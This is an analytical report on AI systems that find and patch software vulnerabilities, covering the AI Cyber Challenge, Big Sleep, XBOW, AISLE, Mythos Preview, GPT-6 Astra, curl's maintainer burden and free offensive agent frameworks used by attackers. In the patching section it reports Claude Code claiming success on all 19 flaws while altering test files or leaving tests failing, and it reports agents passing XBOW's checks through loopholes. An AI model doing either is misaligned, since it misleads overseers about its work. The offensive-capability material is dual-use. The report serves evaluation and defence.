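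The security company Trail of Bits divided the work of its system, Buttercup, into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. It chose mid-priced models because it expected them to be good enough for small, well-defined problems. Four agents handled repair: one diagnosed the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the patch and one analysed failures.

Theori, another security company, gave models the largest role of the three. Its system, RoboDuck, could prove flaws without fuzzing (Theori, 2025), although it also ran fuzzers. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes how a static analyser called Infer generated thousands of possible flaws and agents decided which were real. The agents still followed workflows that people had designed to keep them on task.

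| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Flaws proved | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Correct patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Cost per point | $263 | $181 | $151 |

The three teams' spending doesn't match their descriptions of how much they relied on models. Trail of Bits limited what its models did but spent more than half of its money on them, while Theori spent just over a third. The models in Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, also read 12.8 billion tokens, about six times as many as those in Theori's RoboDuck.

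Theori proved more flaws than Trail of Bits did but submitted 43 wrong patches. The resulting 16.3-point penalty dropped it from second place to third.

### DARPA's results

DARPA (2024) reported that the nearly 40 systems tested on five projects in the semifinal found 22 inserted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) contains the corrected results of the final.

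| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws inserted | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Teams in the final found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the inserted flaws and 80% of those found. DARPA's announcement incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified. Many accounts say that teams found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%, but those percentages are based on an earlier count of 70 inserted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

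Better systems explain only part of the improvement since the semifinal, because the final also used different projects and a different rule for patches. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count, which disadvantaged teams that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. The totals also combine all seven finalists, and no single team proved more than 43 flaws.

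Six of the 18 real flaws were in C code and 12 were in Java. The teams patched 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each successful proof, patch, report verdict or bundle, and gives total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts published by Zhang and colleagues show only about 430 correct, non-duplicate submissions, or roughly $830 each. DARPA probably counted duplicates, since one finalist, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Neither average includes the cost of developing the systems.

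### What fuzzing found alone and what models added

After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the inserted flaws ordinary fuzzing could find. They ran fuzzers on the harnesses that could reach the flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per run, and combined the results of three runs. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often required more elaborate inputs, and many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

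The finalists found 22 flaws that this baseline missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of these were in delta scans, where a model could read the change and reason about what the change had broken. Triggering some flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, and triggering others required an input that would still work after decompression or decoding.

Zhang and colleagues credit most of these finds to models. Trail of Bits, Theori and the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain had built little besides ordinary fuzzing and model-based parts to find flaws, yet each found several that the baseline missed. The inference is reasonable, but longer fuzzing or better starting inputs might also have found some of the 22. However, the baseline already had an advantage over the finalists because it was told which harnesses to use.

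Both the baseline and the finalists failed on seven flaws. Two of these required the input to pass through several cryptographic steps, where a model's small errors accumulated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for checking each step could help. This fits the earlier evidence that tools matter most when they do something the model can't.

Kim, Han and colleagues also broke down Team Atlanta's results by component. Atlantis-Multilang produced 84 of the 118 proofs (71%) that passed the organisers' automatic check, but it also had the largest share of the planned model budget. The first component to submit a proof got the credit, and the systems for C and Java produced 141 duplicates between them, so they would probably have made up some of the loss without Atlantis-Multilang.

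*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that concolic execution, a sophisticated technique that treats a program's checks as equations and solves them to find an input, accounted for only 1.7% of Atlantis's results.

Repair had a different weakness, because automatic checks can confirm that a crash is gone but not that the patch is right. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code and to a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis, then reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. They rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the simple agent's. Some of the rejected patches, for example, stopped a program from hanging by limiting how many times a loop could repeat, without fixing the cause. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong, so the two teams' extra checks may have helped.

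### What broke

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were close to the lead early on but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases. The most likely trigger was Wireshark, a network analysis program whose 47 compiled harnesses filled about a terabyte of disk space. The machine that scheduled work for Lacrosse's system ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. Team Atlanta's system failed on every task from one Java project but scored in all seven phases.

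Systems also lost points over smaller mismatches with real software. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs. Five flaws in a single function differed only by line number, and some systems discarded them as duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that only ran their fuzzing and patching baselines, but ran them reliably, would have finished in the top three. This suggests that dependable engineering was worth more in this contest than most of the finalists' advanced techniques. Having fewer parts did not by itself make a system dependable. Chin and colleagues counted one container image (a packaged piece of software) for RoboDuck and at least 14 for Buttercup, yet both systems stalled.

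### Why the competition can't isolate causes

The finalists differed in their models, tools, structure, spending and submission strategy all at once, and each system had only one scored run. A team that failed to find a flaw may have lacked the ability or may have been offline, and it is often impossible to tell which from the logs. Zhang and colleagues did not run ablations because they would have had to move seven large systems onto one platform and pay for the model use.

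The strongest pattern in the results is that the teams rank in almost the same order by spending on models as by final score, with only Theori and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain swapped. More computation may have improved the results, but crashes could also explain the pattern, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring. Team Atlanta's lead came mostly from the later phases, when some of its rivals had stalled.

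42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing, with models in a supporting role, and would have come second if the scoring had counted only proofs. But the organisers had put many flaws that fuzzers can find into the C projects to test repair, so the team's high number of proofs doesn't show that models are unimportant.

### Later results on the same flaws

All seven teams released their systems, but outsiders could hardly use them at first. Each system depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which no longer exists, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues built a common platform and moved Atlantis's three bug finders onto it. The bug finders then ran on a single machine and found ten new flaws in open-source projects. The platform limits each system's spending and can combine parts from different teams, so it could eventually support the missing ablations. Chin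 and colleagues have not yet measured whether combining systems improves results.

Retests with newer models have concentrated on repair. In these tests, the model receives the crashing input and doesn't have to find the flaw.

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made the most controlled comparison of structures in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*. They rebuilt three common designs and ran them and Claude Code on 19 Java flaws from the competition's delta scans.

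| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 (of 19) | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Team of specialised agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | – | 16 |

The team had no consistent advantage over the single agent. It fixed one more flaw with GPT-5 and five fewer with Sonnet 4.5. It also used about 7.6 times as many tokens on the ten flaws that both designs fixed with GPT-5. Most of its repairs took five to eight calls to its agents, but on one flaw it repeated diagnosis, patching and review until it had made 60 calls and used 586,000 tokens. The single agent fixed the same flaw with about 9,300 tokens.

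Claude Code did best, which fits the strong results of coding agents on hacking challenges. With only 19 flaws, its lead of three over the single agent could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also relied on automatic checks, so some of the patches counted as successful in every row may be wrong. Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws, but in three cases the patched program failed its tests or the agent had altered the test files.

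Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) included a manual review. The team ran ten combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026, on crashes from all 63 flaws. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 and the weakest about 36. Claude Code with a 2025 model, Sonnet 3.7, had fixed 33. The finalists together had patched 43, but they also had to find the flaws and keep their systems running for six days.

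Changing the model usually made more difference than changing the coding agent. GitHub's Copilot, running another company's model, often did as well as that company's own agent, and the gaps were typically a few patches. About 20% of the best combination's patches passed every automatic check but were wrong.

Running several agents reduced this problem somewhat. When another model chose among the patches that had passed the checks, the result usually matched or beat the best single agent. Three candidates were enough, and more didn't reliably help. Because the agents didn't divide the work or communicate, this is evidence for repeated attempts with a selector rather than for a planner and specialists. The results also show that extra attempts can help when no test can reliably identify the right answer.

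The main evidence in favour of teams comes from *Prism*, a patching agent in Atlantis that divides the repair among several teams of agents. *Prism* (2026) reports that it fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws, a success rate 27 to 70 percentage points higher than those of the systems it was compared with. It also fixed 13 of the 21 flaws where the crash report didn't point to the code that needed fixing. Dividing the work may help most in cases like these, where an agent has to search a large codebase, but the result comes from Prism's own developers. Xu and colleagues' team of agents often failed at this kind of search, repeatedly retrieving code without locating the flaw.

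## Real software flaws found by autonomous systems

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted most of the flaws in their test and could check every answer, but software already in use has no complete list of flaws to check against. Since 2024, Google, XBOW, the start-up AISLE, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported that an AI system found flaws nobody had planted, some of them in heavily tested programs. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered, so these reports are good evidence of capability outside tests. They are much weaker evidence of how much scaffolds help, because companies choose which results to publish and seldom run a single agent on the same software for comparison.

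### Confirming that a flaw is real

A model's own claim to have found a flaw isn't worth much, even if the model is usually right. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explains why with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%.

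Flaws are also rare, so a model that judges thousands of pieces of code will raise mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate.

Developers ask the agent for evidence that ordinary software can check. For a memory error, the evidence is an input that crashes the program, as in the AI Cyber Challenge. For a website, XBOW's researchers hide a flag in the target, as in a capture-the-flag challenge. If they can't change the target, their software repeats the agent's attack and checks the effect.

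These checks can fail too. Dolan-Gavitt, who works at XBOW, describes three ways a model passed a check without finding a real flaw, each time through a loophole that XBOW had left in the checking program. Some applications are also designed to allow what a check counts as proof of a flaw. Many home storage systems, for instance, let users read any file on the server.

A reproducible proof shows that a program misbehaves, but an open-source project's maintainers decide whether the misbehaviour is a security vulnerability and how severe it is. If they accept it as one, they usually publish an advisory with a CVE identifier. Each entry in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* gives the severity, the affected versions, and who found and fixed the flaw. The credit goes to people, so an advisory is good evidence that a flaw is real, but not that an AI system found it unaided.

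### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep, an AI agent developed jointly by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory flaw in the database program SQLite (Google Project Zero, 2024). The team believed this was the first time an AI agent had found such a flaw in widely used software. Big Sleep grew out of an earlier project called Naptime. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could browse the code and run the program in a debugger.

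Researchers narrowed the search considerably by collecting recent changes to SQLite, removing the trivial ones, and asking the agent to look for related problems that might remain unfixed. Human researchers use this method, called variant analysis, because one mistake often has a near copy elsewhere. In the successful run, the agent's first test failed because it relied on a missing component. The agent found a substitute and, a few steps later, crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

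The researchers then tried to find the same flaw with 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing, but failed. This was a fairly modest attempt, equivalent to less than ten hours on a 16-core machine. Google Project Zero thought a fuzzer made for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The team reported one success but not how many changes the agent had examined, so the success rate is unknown.

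Google disclosed even less about a later discovery. In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence group had identified a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who were about to use it. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, Google refused to explain how Big Sleep had helped find it. The intelligence group may have told the agent roughly where to look, which would have made the task much easier.

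### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, sometimes for payment. XBOW used it to test its product on live websites without access to their source code. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a coordinator that runs throughout the test and divides it into hundreds of narrow tasks. Short-lived agents carry out these tasks, each starting with an empty context. If one gets stuck, another can try a different approach.

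The agents searched for flaws and attacked the targets, but people were involved before and after. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, staff and language models together worked out which targets each company allowed. They made some mistakes, and one company removed XBOW because the company's rules banned automatic scanners. XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools.

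XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerability reports and reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, adds that XBOW ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025 and then stopped pursuing the ranking. When XBOW published its figures, the companies receiving the reports had decided on 886 of them.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of those decided |
|---|---|---|
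| Fixed | 130 | 15% |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 23% |
| Informative, with no fix needed | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |

About half of the reports therefore described a new flaw that the company accepted. Duplicates are usually real flaws that someone else reported first, and including them raises the share to 72%. These figures contradict XBOW's statement in the same post that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Ziegler's claim of "zero false positives" can be true only in the sense that XBOW could reproduce each effect. Many of the "informative" reports described types of flaw that the company's rules excluded.

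Before turning to HackerOne, XBOW attacked open-source web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. Its agents attacked each application up to 400 times, 100 for each of four kinds of flaw. By August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt's team had reported 174 flaws, of which 22 had CVE identifiers. Another 650 or so were waiting to be reported because finding the right maintainers and sending them reports had proved the hardest part to automate.

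Ziegler argues that architecture matters as much as the model, because a team of fresh agents avoids the errors that accumulate in one long run. The argument is plausible, but the only change the post measures is a switch to GPT-5, which more than doubled the system's performance. There is no comparison test of a plain agent on the same HackerOne targets.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

AISLE sells a system that searches source code for flaws and writes patches for them. Krivka and Vlcek (2026), in *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, describe agents that work through a series of stages, using models from more than one developer. People choose the targets and oversee the system, and on prominent projects they also review the reports. AISLE has published too little about the agents' roles to compare its design closely with the others.

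OpenSSL encrypts a large part of the internet's traffic, and many people and programs have searched it for flaws. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's system found three of the four flaws in OpenSSL's September 2025 advisory, all 12 in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. OpenSSL rated one of the January flaws high severity and all five of the April flaws low severity. The maintainers also accepted AISLE's fixes for ten of the 20 flaws, which is further evidence that the system had identified their causes correctly.

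AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws over three releases, which luck can't plausibly explain. Part of the reason may be that it was searching this project continuously when few others were searching it with AI. By April, other groups had independently reported three of the five flaws AISLE found.

### Claude Mythos Preview in a plain scaffold

Anthropic's set-up was very simple, and the company described it in more detail than the others did. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the model in Claude Code, inside a container that held the target program and its source code and had no internet access. A one-paragraph prompt essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and then either submitted a report with a proof or stated that it had found nothing.

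Two additions made the search more efficient. First, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the researchers then started a separate agent on each file, highest-rated first. Second, after the search, another copy of the model read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

This set-up is closer to many independent attempts with a check at the end than to a hierarchical team. It has no planner or assigned specialists, and the searching agents don't share findings. However, Claude Code can start sub-agents, so some runs may have included small teams.

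Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, with about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the others produced several dozen more findings. If "several dozen" means about 50, that is one finding for every 20 runs, or about $400 per finding. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that processes video, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. One was 16 years old and had been missed by years of fuzzing, though Anthropic thought it would be hard to use in an attack.

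A better model greatly improved results in apparently the same kind of search, without a new team structure. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

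Anthropic said it had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, but most of those ratings came from the model. Contractors checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The sample may not be typical, because Anthropic sends the most severe flaws for checking first. By April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports. These will let outsiders verify later that it had the reports at the time, but not that the reports are correct.

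### GPT-6 Astra's unplanned discoveries

In OpenAI's best-known example, a model found new flaws during a test that only required it to attack known ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an internal benchmark of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model's task was to develop working attacks from these "one-day" flaws, which had all become public between June and August 2026. During the evaluation, GPT-6 Astra also discovered two "zero-day" flaws, meaning ones that nobody had reported, and used them in a chain, in which each flaw provides access needed for the next step.

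In separate tests led by security experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It used the browser flaws to build an attack that could run commands on the underlying machine, and the operating system flaws to build one that gave an ordinary account full control. OpenAI was still reporting the two V8 flaws to the maintainers when it published the results, so outsiders had not yet confirmed them.

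OpenAI's account leaves out the scaffold, the number of runs, the cost and how much the experts guided the model. These omissions matter because OpenAI used the results to rate Astra "Critical" for hacking, making it the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit new flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Without a description of those tools, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a plain coding agent would be enough.

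### Elaborate and simple systems on the same code

The data transfer program and software library curl, which has an estimated 30 billion installations, is the closest thing to a common test for these systems. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published the results of several AI searches for flaws, in which the maintainers judged the findings.

In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview searched curl for flaws on the project's behalf. Sub-agents read the files in parallel, and the main session rechecked their findings against the source code (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits completed a week-long search in cooperation with OpenAI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. AISLE searched curl in August (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*), and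 OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects, searched it in November (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

| Search in 2026 | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 at first count | 5% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

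All the confirmed flaws from Mythos, AISLE and OSS-Scanner were low severity. The rows aren't fully comparable, because not all of the 22 issues from June were claimed to be vulnerabilities, and curl had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability by November.

Fort describes AISLE's result as six to zero. On 24 August, Stenberg had written that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed nothing. AISLE's reports began arriving the same day. The comparison is more credible because the two empty results were public before AISLE's findings and because curl's own team decided which reports counted. It suggests a specialised system can find flaws a strong model has missed.

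However, nobody ensured that the three systems had equal budgets, and AISLE has not said how much computation it used. The other two systems had already searched curl, and the maintainers had fixed the flaws they found. OSS-Scanner also found five more vulnerabilities ten weeks after the result of zero, possibly with a different model and certainly in changed code. AISLE's share of confirmed reports was almost the same as that of Mythos in May, so its advantage was in finding more flaws rather than judging them more accurately.

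After the May search, Stenberg thought the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, while Mythos added only about twenty bugs and one vulnerability. These counts are a poor way to rank the tools because, as he acknowledged, the earlier ones had easier bugs to find. He also considered all modern AI models much better at finding flaws than conventional code analysers.

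A flaw in OpenSSL led to a similar dispute. AISLE reported it in January 2026, and an Anthropic employee reported it independently 63 days later. Fort takes this as a sign that the system around a model matters more than the model, but accepts that one shared discovery can't settle the question. The dates are weak evidence even for that one flaw, because they don't show how long each group had been looking.

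Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, built its system gradually. It began with a prompt of about 450 lines that started several research agents, a "hunter" for each class of attack, and validators that tried to disprove the findings. Cloudflare later built software to coordinate this work across many projects, but it still believes that most of the value is in the prompts, which have changed little. If so, a system's security expertise may matter more than its coordination, though Cloudflare bases this belief on experience rather than an ablation study.

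Unreported failures make all these comparisons harder. A company that searches 100 projects and finds flaws in ten can publish only the ten successes. Anthropic's count of a thousand runs on OpenBSD is useful because it includes the failed runs, but the company still chose which projects to describe. Public CVE counts also leave out searches that found nothing.

These successes show that a frontier model in a general coding agent can at least find serious, previously unknown flaws in mature software if someone pays for enough runs and can check the results. An attacker with an equally capable model could copy Anthropic's set-up with little engineering. However, most of these searches, like the AI Cyber Challenge, covered only the first part of an attack.

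### The burden on maintainers

For curl's maintainers, the main problem in 2025 was false reports. In the first half of that year, only about 5% of reports described a real vulnerability, and many of the rest were AI-generated nonsense. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying for reports on 31 January 2026, to remove the incentive to submit bad ones. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

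The reports then improved, and the workload grew. According to daily.dev's summary, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported in April 2026 that the volume had doubled and the confirmed share was back to about 15–16%. Twice as many reports with three times the share confirmed would mean six times as many genuine vulnerabilities. Unlike a bad report, which the maintainers can dismiss, a genuine one requires a fix, an advisory and a release. In May, Stenberg said he was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026).

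The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes almost immediate relief and says that several other projects took similar breaks. Even so, Stenberg later reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first that curl had rated high since 2023. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with the about 50 that Stenberg had expected in April.

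Invented flaws have practically disappeared, but models still report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that OSS-Scanner reported, the maintainers judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs at all and one to be completely wrong. That last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the definition of a false positive. AISLE counts only one of its 29 reports on curl as false, since most of the others described real bugs, but 23 of the 29 were not vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard.

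AI bug reports often run to hundreds of lines, and many describe combinations of settings that users are unlikely to choose. Each published fix creates more work, because researchers give it to their models and ask them to find similar mistakes, much as Google did with Big Sleep.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users receive the fix. The project accepted that risk because its main maintainers were close to their limit.

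## Free attack frameworks as a minimum standard for testing

An attacker with a capable model doesn't need to build a scaffold like XBOW's or AISLE's, because many hacking scaffolds are free to download. This suggests a minimum standard for capability assessments: don't test a model in a weaker scaffold than anyone can get. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes a similar argument, that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk", because attackers combine a model with a scaffold and tools. (The firm sells cyber defence services.)

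The standard is hard to fault in principle, but it only matters if free scaffolds get better results from a model than the ones assessors already use. General coding agents often do, but there is little evidence either way for most free attack frameworks.

### What anyone can download

A team at Nanyang Technological University released PentestGPT, one of the oldest research agents, in late 2023. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a site that compares security tools, PentestGPT showed that a model could reason about routes of attack, but it needed a person at the keyboard for every command. The second version runs by itself, but its high scores come from its developers' own tests. In the independent test by Peng and colleagues, PentestGPT came last. Researchers still build on the original. *Pen-Strategist* (2026), for example, replaces its planning module with a specially trained model.

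CAI, from Alias Robotics, coordinates agents and security tools. The company produced most measurements of it, including one in which CAI solved fewer than half as many challenges as Claude Code or Codex. Among other studies of CAI, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compares agents' success at attacking and defending, and Schachner and Wachter's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how CAI affects beginners learning to solve security puzzles.

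HexStrike AI, a second type, gives a model access to many security programs through a tool-protocol server. A related group of attack platforms also includes the agents that plan and carry out the attack. According to the security company FireCompass, PentAGI has a coordinator that directs four sub-agents, which search public information, write code, install software and attack. ARTEX and Cairn take a target and an objective from the user. Sabin (2026) explains in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that their agents share findings and change tactics when something fails.

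Coding agents, the third type, give a model a shell, file tools and well-developed context management, but no security expertise beyond its own. They can also use tool-protocol servers. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a competitor describes using Claude Code with a one-line prompt and a tool-protocol server for a reverse-engineering program. The competitor saw no chance of competing without an agent, and the $100-a-month subscription covered the whole competition.

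### How widely people use the attack platforms

Popularity figures on GitHub, where most of these projects are published, are a poor measure of use. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither shows how many people ran the software. PentAGI has more than 14,700 stars, CyberStrikeAI had 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks, and ARTEX had more than 12,000 forks.

*Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the security company Check Point, gives a more direct count, finding 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. This count probably misses private installations, and some of the systems may belong to defenders.

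Attackers use these platforms. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI and reports "numerous incidents" at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. The agency would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). According to Sabin, the security company CrowdStrike found that one group used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

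Such reports are weak evidence of capability. An organisation can be targeted without being breached, and incident reports rarely include the number of failed attacks. People may also have done some of the difficult work. Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* that a human operator steered the agents at key decision points in the 11-day campaign.

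### An independent test of five frameworks

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, compared five free frameworks, all using Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 known web flaws. Each framework first had to identify the flaw. If it failed, the researchers told it what the flaw was and let it try the attack, so the attack scores don't measure complete, unaided attacks. They ran each test with and without a library of attack templates.

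| Framework | Identified, no library | Exploited, no library | Identified, with library | Exploited, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | 27 | 33 | 45 | 45 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 29 | 29 | 43 | 40 |
| RedAmon | 28 | 29 | 43 | 37 |
| Decepticon | 24 | 24 | 44 | 35 |
| NeuroSploit | 26 | 27 | 42 | 31 |

Without the library, the frameworks identified about half of the flaws, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The library added between four and 12 successful attacks for each of the five. But the researchers prepared it together with the test set, so it may suit these targets better than anything an attacker would have.

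Yu and colleagues attribute HexStrike's lead to isolating its parts and shortening long error messages before they can distract the planner. They may be right, but the frameworks also use different tools, so the test can't confirm this explanation. The researchers also didn't run a plain agent with a shell on the same flaws, so their results can't show whether any of the five frameworks would raise a model's score above what an assessor could get with almost no scaffold.

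Peng and colleagues did include plain agents, and both coding agents outscored CyberStrikeAI (listed above as CyberStrike) on the same model. An assessor who chose CyberStrikeAI for its popularity would have got a worse result than one who used Claude Code with a short prompt.

### RAND's tests of people and agents

Two studies by the research institute RAND are often cited as evidence of what free agents do for beginners. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. It gave 157 people security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots.

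The chatbots helped little. On the easiest of three complete attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals were part of the problem, since half of the participants with AI access had a request refused.

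For the second study in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on the same challenges, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totalled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only minimally, to deal with hung processes.

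Despite the title, no novices took part in the second study. The researchers ran the agent themselves and inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same, which is plausible given how simple the prompts were. But the second study used newer models, replaced the chatbot with an agent, and replaced the participants with researchers, so the striking contrast between the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

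IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for beginners. In a competition of 1,078 teams run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams probably chose for themselves whether to use AI, so this wasn't a controlled test. The result could still be consistent with RAND's, because a beginner who keeps redirecting an agent may do worse than one who leaves it alone.

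Sperisen and colleagues also observed one model building on another model's progress against a target, which saved it time and money. They take this as a warning about leaving real systems only partly repaired after an attack. In testing, if an assessor doesn't reset the target between runs, the second model will look faster and cheaper than it is. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by destroying and rebuilding each target before every run.

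### The argument for a public baseline

The main argument for the standard is that scaffolds keep improving after a model's release. ARTEX appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. An assessment completed in June couldn't have included ARTEX, yet anyone could later run the assessed model in it. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw them if a better scaffold appears.

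Other evidence suggests that a better scaffold can change how an existing model is rated, as it did for one low-ranked model in Booz Allen's study. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) describes how earlier researchers solved every challenge in three categories of a security benchmark and concluded that previous testers had not brought out the models' full capabilities. Revisions to Cochise may have had a similar effect on nearly the same model.

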